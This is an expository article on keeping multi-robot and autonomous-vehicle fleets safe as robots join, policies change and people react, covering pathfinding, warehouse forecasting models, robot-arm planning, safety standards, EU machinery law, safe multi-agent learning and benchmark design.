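A central program called the traffic manager can coordinate a fleet of drive units by dividing the floor into cells and planning a route for every robot. Researchers call this problem multi-agent pathfinding. In its "lifelong" version, each robot gets a new destination when it reaches the old one. *Stress-Relief Annealing* (2026), a paper on warehouse layouts, sets out the usual rules. At each time step, a robot either stays in its cell or moves to an adjacent one. Two robots may never be in the same cell at the same time or swap cells in a single step. The aim is to finish as many tasks as possible in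 a given time.

The manager can enforce these rules with a reservation table. If robot 3 has reserved the cell at a crossing for step 7, robot 5 has to cross at another time or take another route. If robot 3 moves from cell A to cell B, robot 5 cannot move from B to A in the same step.

One common method, prioritised planning, ranks the robots. They plan in rank order, each avoiding the reservations already in the table. The order matters because a low-ranked robot may have no route left. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose the order, and the trained network tends to rank robots stuck in congestion higher. The fleet completed 25 per cent more tasks on average than with random orders, although a random order is easy to beat. A poor order slows the fleet but does not cause a collision,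 because the planner still checks every route against the reservations.

When a ninth robot is added, the manager has one more route to plan. The operator does not have to retrain the other eight, because they follow routes and do not rely on behavior they learned together. But the manager needs accurate data about the new robot. Suppose the old robots cross a cell in 1 second and the new one takes 1.5 seconds. If the manager plans with the old figure, the new robot is 5 seconds late after ten cells and may still be in a cell that the manager has assigned to another robot. A more robust rule gives a robot its next cell only after the previous occupant has reported leaving it, so that a wrong figure causes a delay rather than a collision.

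### The twelfth robot on a loop of 12 cells

Suppose a one-way loop has 12 cells, and a robot may move only into a cell that is already empty. With 11 robots, the one behind the empty cell moves in, which frees a cell for the next robot, so all 11 keep circulating. A twelfth robot fills the last empty cell, and then no robot can move. No robots have collided, so a cost that counts collisions stays at zero.

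On the 12-cell loop, each robot added after the sixth reduces the number that can move in one step. A robot can move only into an empty cell, so with $n$ robots, at most the smaller of $n$ and $12-n$ can move in one step. Six evenly spaced robots can all move at every step and complete a lap in 12 steps. With nine robots, only three can move per step. With 11, only one can, and a lap takes 132 steps.

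The deadlock is possible only because each robot must wait until the next cell is empty. The usual pathfinding rules forbid robots only from sharing a cell or swapping cells, so under those rules all 12 robots could advance at once, each into the cell that the robot ahead is leaving. But they would have to start at exactly the same moment, and if one failed to start, the robot behind would run into it. Waiting for an empty cell prevents that collision.

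The manager can avoid the deadlock by limiting the number of robots on the loop and holding any others at the entrance. Plug-and-play control similarly rejects a part that the network cannot accommodate. A limit of 11 keeps the robots moving, but a limit of six gives higher throughput. Neither limit helps if a robot breaks down on the loop, because the others cannot pass it.

Debbas, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Collision GAT*, saw many similar stalls in simulation. They trained a network to warn a controller when a proposed move would cause a collision. In the first test, robots followed fixed waypoints, and the controller responded to warnings by slowing robots down or making them wait. None of the 100 runs had a collision, but 34 stalled, and only 846 of the 994 robots reached their goals. In a second test, on grids, the controller responded to warnings by looking for another route, and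 all 995 robots reached their goals without a collision.

The two tests used different maps and controllers, so they do not isolate the benefit of finding another route. Robots vanished when they reached their goals, which removed one source of congestion, and no robot joined during a run. The network itself does not guarantee safety. On separate test data for continuous motion, it detected 99.96 per cent of the unsafe moves, and about 9 per cent of its warnings were false alarms.

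### What Amazon's models predict

In June 2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 facilities. It also introduced DeepFleet, a set of models that it said would improve the fleet's travel time by 10 per cent, but did not explain in the announcement how it arrived at that figure. In a later article about the research, Amazon describes the 10 per cent as a gain in efficiency. It also says there that DeepFleet can already help assign tasks to robots, but ends the article by naming congestion forecasts as the first use and task assignment as a longer-term goal.

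The technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), measures only how well the models predict traffic. The models learned from records of Amazon's robots at work, and each forecasts what the robots on a floor will do next. Amazon wrote the robots' planning software, so it could simulate the floor instead, but it says simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power.

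The four models represent the floor differently:

- The robot-centric model looks at one robot at a time, together with the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest cells and the 100 nearest objects.
- The robot-floor model combines each robot's recent history with the state of the whole floor.
- The image-floor model treats the floor as an image in which each cell is a pixel.
- The graph-floor model treats cells as points in a network, linked wherever a robot can move from one to another.

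Amazon's researchers tested the models on seven days of data from seven floors left out of the training data. Each model predicted 60 seconds of movement, which the researchers compared with what the robots did.

| Model | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
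| Image-floor | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

The position error is the average distance between the predicted and real paths, after aligning them in time as closely as possible. The congestion error is the relative error in the predicted share of travel time that robots spend delayed by other robots. If a trip takes 100 seconds and would take 80 on an empty floor, that share is 20 per cent, and an error of 3.4 per cent would put the forecast off by about 0.7 percentage points.

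A forecast that is off by almost 9 m is too inaccurate to keep two robots apart, but it can still help steer robots away from a part of the floor that is about to become crowded. In the robot-centric model's simulated forecasts, a separate program prevents collisions by making a robot wait for any cell that another robot has already reserved.

The models differ in size and training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of their designs. Still, the robot-centric model had the lowest position and congestion errors, with far fewer parameters than the two largest models. This result is encouraging for a growing fleet because the model uses only information about a robot's surroundings, however many robots are on the floor.

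The seven unseen floors are a good test of new layouts, but the paper does not separately test a floor that has just received more robots or a new type of robot. The models learned how robots move under Amazon's existing planning software. If Amazon uses the forecasts to send robots along other routes, the traffic will gradually become less like the training data, and the models will need new records.

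### Eight arms around one workpiece

Robot arms in a factory often share a much smaller space than warehouse robots do. Engineers usually plan the arms' movements by hand, which can take hundreds or thousands of hours, and they have to plan again when the tasks or the layout change. *RoboBallet* (Lai, Go and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to do this planning for up to eight arms and 40 tasks. For each task, any one of the arms has to bring its tip to a given position and angle, and the arms have to avoid 30 box-shaped obstacles.

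The network represents the arms, tasks and obstacles as a graph and uses the same learned functions for every pair of the same kind. It was trained by reinforcement learning in about a million random simulated layouts. It could then plan for new layouts without further training. Even with eight arms and 40 tasks, each planning step took about 0.3 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

Every tenth of a second, the network proposes a speed for each of an arm's seven joints. The simulator then checks whether the movement would make the arm hit itself, another arm or an obstacle. If so, it stops all of that arm's joints for the step and, during training, subtracts a penalty from the reward. The network was therefore trained with a simple safety filter that falls back on staying still, as ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' factored shields do.

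A real moving arm cannot stop instantly, so this check alone would not be enough in a factory. Lai and colleagues suggest generating the whole movement in simulation, where engineers can inspect and smooth it before any real arm moves. They did this for four real arms, using a network trained to keep an additional 1 cm of clearance. They tested eight arms only in simulation.

Four arms took about 7.5 seconds on average to complete 20 tasks. Eight arms took 4.5 seconds, which is 40 per cent less, although the paper gives the reduction as 60 per cent. The researchers optimised the arms' positions in each case, so adding four arms to an existing cell without optimising the layout again might help less. All the arms were the same model, and the paper leaves arms with different abilities to future work. It also proposes that the network could quickly produce a new plan when an arm breaks down,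 but reports no test of this.

A factory has an advantage over a robotaxi fleet because it can stop the cell, add the arm, compute a new plan, check every movement and start again. Nothing moves during the changeover, but the factory loses production while the cell is stopped.

Some robots keep learning while they work. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), fleets of up to 96 robots pooled their experience of five manipulation tasks, some of which involved soft objects or tools. With the largest fleet for each task, the trained policies succeeded in 93.3 to 99.2 per cent of attempts. During the run with 96 robots, a local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, but faults took up only 1.3 per cent of total robot time. On average, each robot had a fault about every 35 hours and lost a little under half an hour to it. The remaining robots continued collecting data, whereas a single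 breakdown on the 12-cell loop would have stopped every robot. These figures measure success and availability, and provide little evidence about the safety of people nearby.

### Sharing out tasks as robots come and go

Jobs also have to be assigned to robots. *SOAR* (2026), developed with Geekplus, uses reinforcement learning to jointly assign orders and schedule the robots that fetch the shelves. PLATO, described earlier, learns to choose tasks in a team whose members change, but it has no performance guarantee. *Submodular Policy Learning for Distributed Task Allocation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Ballotta and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method that has one.

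SubMAPL is a method for tasks with diminishing returns. For example, suppose two robots inspect shelves with cameras. If each camera covers ten shelves, but six of those shelves are covered by both, the second robot adds only four shelves to the total.

During training, each robot works out how much every action open to it would add, given what the others are doing. It then updates its policy $\pi_i$ by the rule

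$$\pi_i'(a)\;\propto\;\pi_i(a)\,e^{\eta\, g_i(a)},$$

where $g_i(a)$ is the amount that action $a$ would add and $\eta$ is the step size. If a robot is equally likely to inspect an aisle where it would add ten shelves and one where it would add four, and $\eta$ is 0.1, it will choose the better aisle about 65 per cent of the time after one update.

When robots arrive or leave, SubMAPL carries the remaining robots' policies over to the new team. Liu and colleagues prove that the total result is at least half the best possible result, minus several losses, one of which grows with turnover. That half becomes a third in some cases where the value of an inspection depends on what the team has already covered. The proof applies to policies stored as tables, which suit small problems better than large ones. In simulated coverage tasks, SubMAPL did better than the methods it was compared with.

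Two assumptions are doubtful on a factory floor. The first is that robots' actions do not affect when they arrive or leave. A robot that drives further drains its battery sooner, so it leaves to charge earlier. The second is that an additional robot's action never makes the team's result worse. This holds for cameras, since adding a view does not remove any shelf from coverage. It fails on the crowded loop, where adding the twelfth robot reduces traffic from one move per step to none.

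SubMAPL's stated objective, like PLATO's, does not limit collisions, so SubMAPL would also need a traffic manager or a safety filter to carry out the tasks it assigns.

### How far away must a person be?

Traffic managers plan for robots, but people also walk onto factory floors. A factory protects them with a separate safety layer of sensors and controllers that can override any command from the planner or the learned policy. If a person comes too close to a robot, this layer triggers a protective stop, which halts the robot but lets it resume its program later. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand.

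Stopping for everyone who walks past would waste a lot of time. With speed and separation monitoring, a robot may keep moving while a person is nearby, as long as it could still stop before reaching them. The required distance appeared in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 in 2016, and the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, took over that material. For constant speeds it is

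$$S_p = v_h\,(T_r+T_s)+v_r\,T_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r.$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, usually assumed to be a walking pace of 1.6 m/s towards the robot. $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person, $T_r$ is the time before the robot starts to brake, $T_s$ is the time it then takes to stop, and $S_s$ is the distance it covers while braking. $C$ allows for how far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

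Suppose an old robot moves at 0.5 m/s and a new one at 2 m/s. Both react in 0.1 seconds and brake at 2.5 m/s², so the old robot stops 0.2 seconds after it starts braking and the new one after 0.8 seconds. Let $C$, $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ add up to 0.3 m.

| Part of the distance | Old robot | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 0.48 m | 1.44 m |
| Robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.05 m | 0.20 m |
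| Robot brakes | 0.05 m | 0.80 m |
| Reach and measurement errors | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Required distance | 0.88 m | 2.74 m |

The new robot needs about three times as much room, and more than half of that is to allow for the person walking. If the factory kept the old setting of 0.88 m, the new robot could hit an approaching person about a quarter of a second after the sensor detected them, while still moving at about 1.6 m/s.

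When someone comes within 2.74 m, the new robot can slow down instead of stopping. With a person 1.5 m away, the formula allows it to move at about 1.1 m/s. But it will then do less work in a busy area than its top speed suggests, and if it keeps slowing down for people, it will also delay the robots behind it.

As with the Backup-Horizon CBF, the policy can change without affecting the protection, provided the safety controller enforces a maximum speed. However, the braking figure must stay correct. If wear reduces the new robot's braking from 2.5 to 2 m/s², the robot needs 3.26 m.

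### What the standard and EU law require

The current edition of ISO 10218 replaced the 2011 edition in February 2025. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that build them into a working installation. The standard mainly covers robot arms, and ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, so ISO 10218 has no legal compliance date of its own.

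Part 2 requires the integrator to assess the risks of the complete installation, including its layout and tasks, and to verify that the protective measures work. Adding a ninth robot changes the installation, so the old assessment no longer describes it. A new policy may also change the installation if it makes a robot move through places or at speeds that the assessment did not cover.

Under the EU Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, adding a robot can change who is legally responsible. The regulation entered into force in July 2023 and applies from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January. Until then, the 2006 Machinery Directive applies.

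Under the regulation, a change to a machine already on the market or in use is a "substantial modification" if it meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes certain new protective measures necessary, such as guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system.

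The change can be physical or digital, so a software update can qualify. A company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected machinery. It must assess the risks, carry out the conformity assessment and declare that the machinery complies with the law.

Adding a robot is therefore not always a substantial modification. If the manufacturer designed the installation for up to ten robots of the same type, the design already covers a ninth. The fast new robot in the example is more likely to count as a substantial modification if nobody planned for it, because the factory would need sensors that cover 2.74 m and a reprogrammed safety controller. A retrained policy that stays within the same enforced limits on speed and space probably would not count as one.

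The regulation also has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover changes in behaviour that the manufacturer can foresee when it puts the machine on the market. The control system must not let the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. Software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions, and the company must keep this data for a year.

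Under the strictest rule, an independent body must take part in the conformity assessment when machine learning performs the safety function itself and its behaviour can evolve. This would cover a safety filter that keeps learning on the job, but not a policy that learns routes while a conventional controller handles safety. It is less clear whether the rule covers a network such as CollisionGAT if its developers train it once and then freeze it, because it no longer evolves in use.

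## What if other road users change their behaviour in response to the fleet?

A factory can stop its robots while it installs a new plan, but a robotaxi company cannot stop the other drivers on the road, and those drivers learn too. Suppose they usually leave two seconds between cars, and a fleet learns from months of recordings to merge into such gaps. Its cars then merge more often, and some drivers respond by shortening their gaps to 1.5 seconds. The recordings were accurate when the company made them, but they no longer describe the road because the fleet's own update changed how those people drive.

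The company can record the new behaviour and update the policy again, but drivers may then respond again. Whether this loop settles depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose drivers change their behaviour by $a$ units for every unit of change in the fleet's policy, and retraining on the new data changes the policy by $b$ units for every unit of change in drivers' behaviour. Each round then multiplies the change by $ab$. If $ab=0.5$, a first change of 1 leads to changes of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, shrinking towards zero. If $ab=1.2$, each change is 20 per cent larger than the last.

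A company can stop contributing to the feedback loop by keeping its policy fixed until drivers have adapted to it, but it can't stop a rival from changing its own fleet's policy in the meantime.

### Twenty-two drivers and two routes

*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman et al., 2025) simulates this feedback loop for route choice. Every day, 22 drivers travel between the same two places by either a short route or a longer one that has priority. If everyone takes the short route, the average trip lasts 53.1 seconds. If everyone takes the long one, it lasts 65.9 seconds, but a driver who switches alone to the short route takes even longer. Both patterns are therefore stable, although the first is better for everybody.

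After 200 simulated days, the researchers replaced ten of the drivers, 45 per cent of the traffic, with automated vehicles. These vehicles drove exactly like the people they replaced, except that each learned which route to take, with its own travel time as the penalty. A single automated vehicle quickly found the best route with every algorithm tried. With ten learning at once, five of seven standard MARL algorithms never settled in about 8,000 days of training. Some algorithms began to fail with only three to five learning vehicles.

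The table shows average travel times after training, for simulations that started with everyone on the short route. In the last two columns, human drivers also switched routes with a probability of 10 per cent.

| Algorithm | Humans, fixed routes | All vehicles, fixed routes | Humans, switching | All vehicles, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automated vehicles | 53.1 s | 53.1 s | – | – |
| MAPPO | 51.2 s | 54.0 s | 78.0 s | 72.3 s |
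| IPPO | 55.9 s | 57.4 s | 74.1 s | 70.1 s |
| QMIX | 66.2 s | 67.0 s | 63.2 s | 65.6 s |
| VDN | 67.1 s | 68.0 s | 72.1 s | 72.2 s |
| IQL | 67.9 s | 68.3 s | 63.6 s | 65.9 s |
| MASAC | 70.1 s | 69.7 s | 68.8 s | 70.0 s |
| ISAC | 71.5 s | 71.8 s | 66.4 s | 68.1 s |

When human drivers kept to fixed routes, the five algorithms that failed to settle made the average trip 26 to 35 per cent longer. MAPPO and IPPO came close to restoring the original traffic, but only after about 6,000 days, or more than 16 years of commuting. Over the whole simulation, the average human driver lost between 12 and 36 hours, depending on the algorithm, or roughly 5 to 16 seconds per trip.

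MAPPO's figure of 51.2 seconds does not show that human drivers benefited. The 12 remaining drivers leave at different times from the ten whom the vehicles replaced, so their average already differed from the whole group's before the replacement. The columns for all vehicles give a fairer comparison.

Once human drivers also switched routes, MAPPO and IPPO went from best to worst for them. The automated vehicles still converged, but on the long route, and traffic moved from the good pattern to the bad one. An algorithm that converges reliably can therefore lock in a poor outcome.

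When the simulation began with everyone on the long route, the delays were smaller and affected the automated vehicles. The five algorithms that failed to settle raised the overall average travel time from 65.9 seconds to between 68.5 and 71.3, while human drivers became slightly faster because they stayed on the road with priority. Central control did not reliably solve the problem either. Starting from the good pattern, centralised versions of MAPPO and IPPO both ended with an average of 75.2 seconds.

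These simulations are limited evidence about real cities, because the network is tiny and the 10 per cent rule is a crude model of adaptation, in which a driver switches whether or not the other route is faster. They measure travel time, so they provide no evidence about collisions. The most contestable assumption is that the fleet learns from scratch in live traffic, since a company would normally train it in a simulator first. Psarou and colleagues reply that no current simulator models human route choice well enough, and that a real network can offer as many as $10^{40}$ feasible routes between two places. A company could still start from ordinary navigation software and change it a little at a time, which the study did not test.

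### Leaving a margin for the response

Small changes also make it possible to carry a statistical guarantee from one policy to the next. Conformal prediction turns a record of past prediction errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose a car predicts where a pedestrian will walk, and the company has recorded the largest error in each of $n$ earlier encounters. To be wrong at most a fraction $\delta$ of the time, it sorts the errors and takes the one in position

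$$k=\big\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\big\rceil .$$

With 99 encounters and $\delta=0.05$, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 m, the car adds 0.8 m to its normal clearance around the predicted position. The next error has at least a 95 per cent chance of staying within this bound, however good or bad the predictor is.

The proof requires the new encounter to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning the order in which they happened doesn't affect their probability. A policy update breaks this condition. If the car now approaches crossings faster, pedestrians may hesitate or step back, and the old errors are then of little use for predicting the new ones.

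*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses this circularity. It computes the usual bound from data collected under the current policy, then enlarges it by the most that the planned update could change other people's movements. In a simplified form, the new margin is

$$q_{\text{new}}=q+L\,\Delta,$$

where $q$ is the old margin, $\Delta$ is the size of the policy change and $L$ is the largest shift in a pedestrian's position that one unit of change can cause.

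Suppose the car plans to approach 1 m/s faster, and each additional 1 m/s can shift a pedestrian's path by up to 0.5 m. The margin then grows from 0.8 to 1.3 m. If the street has room for a margin of only 1.5 m, the speed may rise by at most 1.4 m/s in one update. The car then collects data under the new policy, recalculates $q$ and can update the policy again. The paper also gives conditions under which the updates and margins converge. These conditions resemble the requirement that $ab$ be below 1 in the merging example.

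The weak point is $L$, because the paper tests the method on simulated encounters between a car and a pedestrian, where a known model generates the pedestrian's reactions. Nobody has such a model for real pedestrians, and an estimate from past updates may be too low for a new kind of manoeuvre. The correction $L\Delta$ also covers only reactions to the planned update, so it misses other changes that make the data outdated, such as a rival company changing its software in the same week. A 95 per cent bound also allows errors above the bound in about 50 of every 1,000 encounters, so the car needs a way to brake when one occurs.

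### When nobody has a reason to change

The loop would stop by itself at a Nash equilibrium, and both traffic patterns in the route-choice simulation qualify as one. A generalised Nash equilibrium adds constraints that the agents share, such as keeping a safe distance. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, define it for a team with one objective $J$ and a set $\mathcal{F}$ of joint policies that respect the constraints. A joint policy $\pi^*$ in $\mathcal{F}$ is an equilibrium if

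$$J(\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i})\le J(\pi^*)\quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } \pi_i \text{ with } (\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i})\in\mathcal{F}.$$

In words, no agent can improve the result alone without breaking the shared constraints.

Such an equilibrium may not be the best the team can do. Suppose two robots share an aisle. Each can drive at up to 2 m/s, but their speeds may add up to no more than 3 m/s. Robot 1 carries urgent parts, so the team's reward is twice robot 1's speed plus robot 2's speed. If robot 1 drives at 1 m/s and robot 2 at 2 m/s, the reward is 4. Robot 1 cannot speed up without breaking the limit, and robot 2 would lower the reward by slowing down. Neither robot can raise the reward by changing its speed alone, but swapping speeds would raise it to 5.

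Li and Azizan give each agent two policies. The safety policy ignores the task and tries only to keep the group safe. To evaluate the agents' joint safety policy, the algorithm uses a function $h$ that is non-negative in safe states. It follows the group from a state $x_0$ onwards and computes

$$S(x_0)=\inf\big\{\beta\,h(x_0),\;\beta^2 h(x_1),\;\beta^3 h(x_2),\;\dots\big\},$$

where $x_1, x_2,\dots$ are the states that follow, $\beta$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and inf stands for the greatest lower bound of the list. The discount never changes the sign of $h$, so the value is non-negative exactly when the group stays safe forever. The agents improve their safety policies one at a time, each treating the others' current policies as given. For eight robots with five actions each, one round of updates compares 40 actions per state instead of the 390,625 joint actions.

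The task policy then seeks reward within the set of states that the safety policies can keep safe. The agents again take turns, and each may choose only actions after which the safety policies could still protect the group, much as the Backup-Horizon CBF allows only actions after which every car can still brake. An agent always has at least one permitted action, because it can keep its current one. Outside the safe set, the task policy copies the safety policy.

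Neither value can fall during these updates, and both have an upper limit, so the process converges. Li and Azizan prove that it ends in a generalised Nash equilibrium. Their proof assumes a fixed group of agents, finitely many states and actions, and exact calculation of every value. Each policy also depends on the full state of the group.

The assumption of a shared reward is the hardest to satisfy on a public road. Rival fleets compete for the same passengers, and human drivers do not take turns updating their policies. Adding a vehicle also changes the game, so the old equilibrium may no longer be an equilibrium.

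The practical version, MADAC, replaces the exact calculations with neural networks, and Li and Azizan acknowledge that it does not strictly inherit the guarantee. They tested it on three simulated robots, dividing each robot's joints among two to four agents. MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, generally with no more violations by the end of training. In the half-cheetah tests, though, it learned to run fast and broke the speed limit heavily before it learned to obey it. Other road users would be exposed to that phase if the learning happened in traffic.

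### Controlling the fleet as a crowd

Taking turns to update also becomes slow with thousands of vehicles. Mean-field control avoids this problem by describing the fleet as a distribution $\mu$, the share of vehicles in each place. All vehicles use the same policy, and each responds to its own position and to $\mu$ instead of tracking every other vehicle. The mathematics assumes infinitely many identical, cooperating vehicles.

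Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, add a safety constraint on the distribution, $h(\mu_t)\ge C$, at every step $t$. Their algorithm has to learn how vehicles move, so its predicted distribution $\tilde\mu_t$ may be wrong. It therefore plans with a stricter limit:

$$h(\tilde\mu_t)\;\ge\; C+L_h\,d_t.$$

Here $d_t$ bounds the distance between the predicted and the true distribution, and $L_h$ limits how fast $h$ can change with that distance. As in the conformal method, the extra margin is a bound on the error multiplied by a bound on its effect. It shrinks as data accumulate. The guarantee holds with high probability if the algorithm's estimate of its own uncertainty is reliable, but the neural networks in the experiments do not ensure this.

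The main experiment used vehicle records from Shenzhen, China, from 2016. The simulated operator moved idle cars every 15 minutes between 7 and 10 pm, with the aim of matching the pattern of demand. A constraint kept the cars from all gathering in the centre. It required a minimum entropy,

$$H(\mu)=-\sum_j \mu_j\ln\mu_j ,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the share of cars in cell $j$ of a 25-by-25 grid. Entropy is highest when the cars are spread evenly. The limit was 85 per cent of the maximum, which corresponds to an even spread over about 238 of the 625 cells. The demand pattern itself reached only 67 per cent, or about 75 cells.

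The learned policy kept to the limit throughout the evening and sent cars to residential areas in the north-west and north-east. A version without the constraint served demand well but broke the limit. Learning took about 80 simulated days when one vehicle reported its trips and 15 when ten did. "Safety" here means access to the service, and the constraint does not keep cars physically apart.

Jusup and colleagues also applied the policy to finite fleets. It worked better with larger fleets, and already performed very well with 10,000 vehicles, compared with the roughly 17,000 operating in Shenzhen in 2016. The policy sent some cars into water or to places without roads, partly because the constraint applies to the fleet as a whole rather than to each car.

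For small fleets, the approximation fails in two ways. First, random variation matters more. If a district should have 1 per cent of the cars and their positions are independent, a fleet of 10,000 will typically have between 90 and 110 there, while a fleet of 100 will often have none. Second, the constraint can become impossible to satisfy, because a fleet of $m$ cars can occupy at most $m$ cells and so its entropy cannot exceed $\ln m$. On the Shenzhen grid, a fleet of fewer than 238 cars would break the 85 per cent limit wherever the cars were. An operator that withdraws vehicles has to relax the limit or use larger cells.

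The requirement that vehicles be identical is also a problem for a mixed fleet. An operator could describe each type by its own distribution, but a new type starts out as a small fleet. The simulation also leaves out feedback, since demand stays the same wherever the cars go. In a real city, better service in the north-west might attract more passengers there, and a rival might move its cars elsewhere.

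### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

Learned controllers have already driven among people who could respond to them. In November 2022, a research consortium called CIRCLES put 100 cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to try to smooth out stop-and-go waves. These waves form when drivers brake slightly harder than the car ahead, and the slowdown grows as it travels back through the traffic.

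The researchers trained some of the controllers with reinforcement learning. They did this in simulation, using recorded driving from the same motorway, and rewarded the controllers for saving fuel, including the fuel of the cars behind. On the road, the controllers worked through the cars' adaptive cruise control and relied on basic measurements such as the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Limits on the gap kept a car from following too closely or falling too far behind. A human driver steered and could take over at any time.

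Cameras along the motorway recorded the surrounding traffic. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a paper from the project, reports a trend of 15 to 20 per cent lower energy use around the controlled cars, and less variation in speed. It also says that precise measurement from so much video is difficult. Cars near a controlled vehicle may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as their lane.

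The test shows that a learned policy can work in open traffic with a person at the wheel and firm limits on its actions. It provides little evidence about the loop, because the policies had finished training before the cars joined the traffic, and other drivers had only days to get used to them. A controlled car smooths traffic partly by leaving more room ahead. If drivers learned over several months to cut into that room, the benefit could shrink, and retraining the controllers to leave less room would change the traffic again.

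## How can it be shown that a fleet is still safe after a change?

The test on Interstate 24 measured one set of controllers in one week's traffic. If the researchers had retrained the controllers or doubled the number of cars, someone would have had to decide how much of the old evidence still applied. The usual benchmarks offer little help with this decision, because most keep the group, its dynamics and its rules fixed.

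### What the benchmarks hold fixed

When Gu and colleagues developed MACPO, SafeMARL had no public benchmark, so they built Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* credits the same group with a third benchmark, Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym.

The first two contain the walking robots and robot arms used to test MACPO. Isaac Gym runs its physics on a graphics processor, so it can run many copies of a task at once. In one of its tasks, two robotic hands turn two objects around each other, with different parts of the hands as the agents. The cost depends on how far one particular finger moves.

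The list of agents never changes in any of the three benchmarks, and the standard tasks also keep the physics and cost function fixed. A researcher could edit the code to weaken a joint halfway through a task, but results from such private variants would be hard to compare.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an attacker to the task with the two hands. It corrupts what the agents observe and measures how much less safe the group becomes. This kind of disturbance is closer to a faulty sensor than to a new teammate. Other recent tests change the group or its dynamics, but none covers everything a fleet goes through.

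| Test | Agents join or leave | Dynamics change | Rules change | Safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three SafeMARL benchmarks | No | No | No | Cost |
| Simulated wildfire (Saleh Abadi and colleagues) | Yes | Only in the 2025 version, as equipment wear | No | None, only reward |
| Running robots that lose legs (Coursey and colleagues) | No, a single agent | Yes, between training phases | No | Cost |
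| Recorded roundabout traffic (Xu and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Collisions |

Driving simulators are more flexible. In CARLA, an open-source simulator, a program can add or remove cars and change their tyre friction while the simulation runs. Rain in CARLA changes the camera images but not the tyres' grip, so a tester who wants a wet road has to lower the friction separately. SUMO, which simulates city traffic, lets a program change speed limits during a run. The software for a changeover test therefore exists, but researchers lack an agreed set of changes and a standard way to score them.

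### A proposal for a changeover test

The following design is a proposal, not an existing benchmark. Sixteen simulated cars drive round a roundabout for 60,000 steps, or 100 minutes at ten steps per second. Four changes happen at random times, at least 10,000 steps apart:

- A van joins, with weaker brakes and a policy from a separate training process.
- A car stops sending messages but stays on the road.
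- The speed limit falls.
- The brakes of three cars fade from 5 to 4 m/s² over 5,000 steps.

The simulator sends the cars the new speed limit but gives them no notice of the change to the brakes, so the test also measures whether the cars can detect a change on their own. The organisers should keep some kinds of change secret, since developers would otherwise train for the four on the list.

The test counts violations separately before, during and after each changeover. Suppose two groups each have 40 violations over 60,000 steps. In the first group, all 40 happen in the 1,000 steps after the van arrives. In the second, one happens every 1,500 steps throughout. The totals are the same, but the first group copes badly with newcomers, while the second drives badly all the time.

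To find where the changeover ends, let $v(t)$ be the violation rate over the last 1,000 steps and $t_0$ the time of the change. The recovery time is

$$T_{\text{rec}}=\min\big\{\tau\ge 0:\; v(t)\le v_{\text{ref}}+\epsilon\ \text{ for all } t\in[t_0+\tau,\;t_0+\tau+W]\big\}.$$

Here $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the violation rate of a group that trained under the new conditions from the start, $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance, and $W$ is a waiting period, for example 5,000 steps. The waiting period prevents a brief run of luck from counting as recovery. The old violation rate would be an unfair reference because driving with worn brakes may be harder no matter how long the group adapts. The reward needs a separate recovery time because cars could avoid all violations by standing still.

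The last measure is how often the safety filter found no safe action. A group that had no collisions but spent 50 steps without a safe action was lucky, and a collision count alone would not show that.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one changeover in 1,000 leads to a collision, a group would have to complete about 3,000 changeovers in the test without a collision. That takes 750 runs if all four kinds of change are counted together, and 3,000 if each kind needs its own result. This is practical in simulation, but a real fleet may not go through 3,000 changeovers in its lifetime.

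### No deaths in 250 million miles

The figure of 3,000 comes from a rule that also applies to miles on the road. If the true rate of some event is $r$ per mile, and events happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. This chance falls to 5 per cent when $rn=\ln 20$, which is almost exactly 3. A fleet with no events in $n$ miles can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that

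$$r\;\le\;\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

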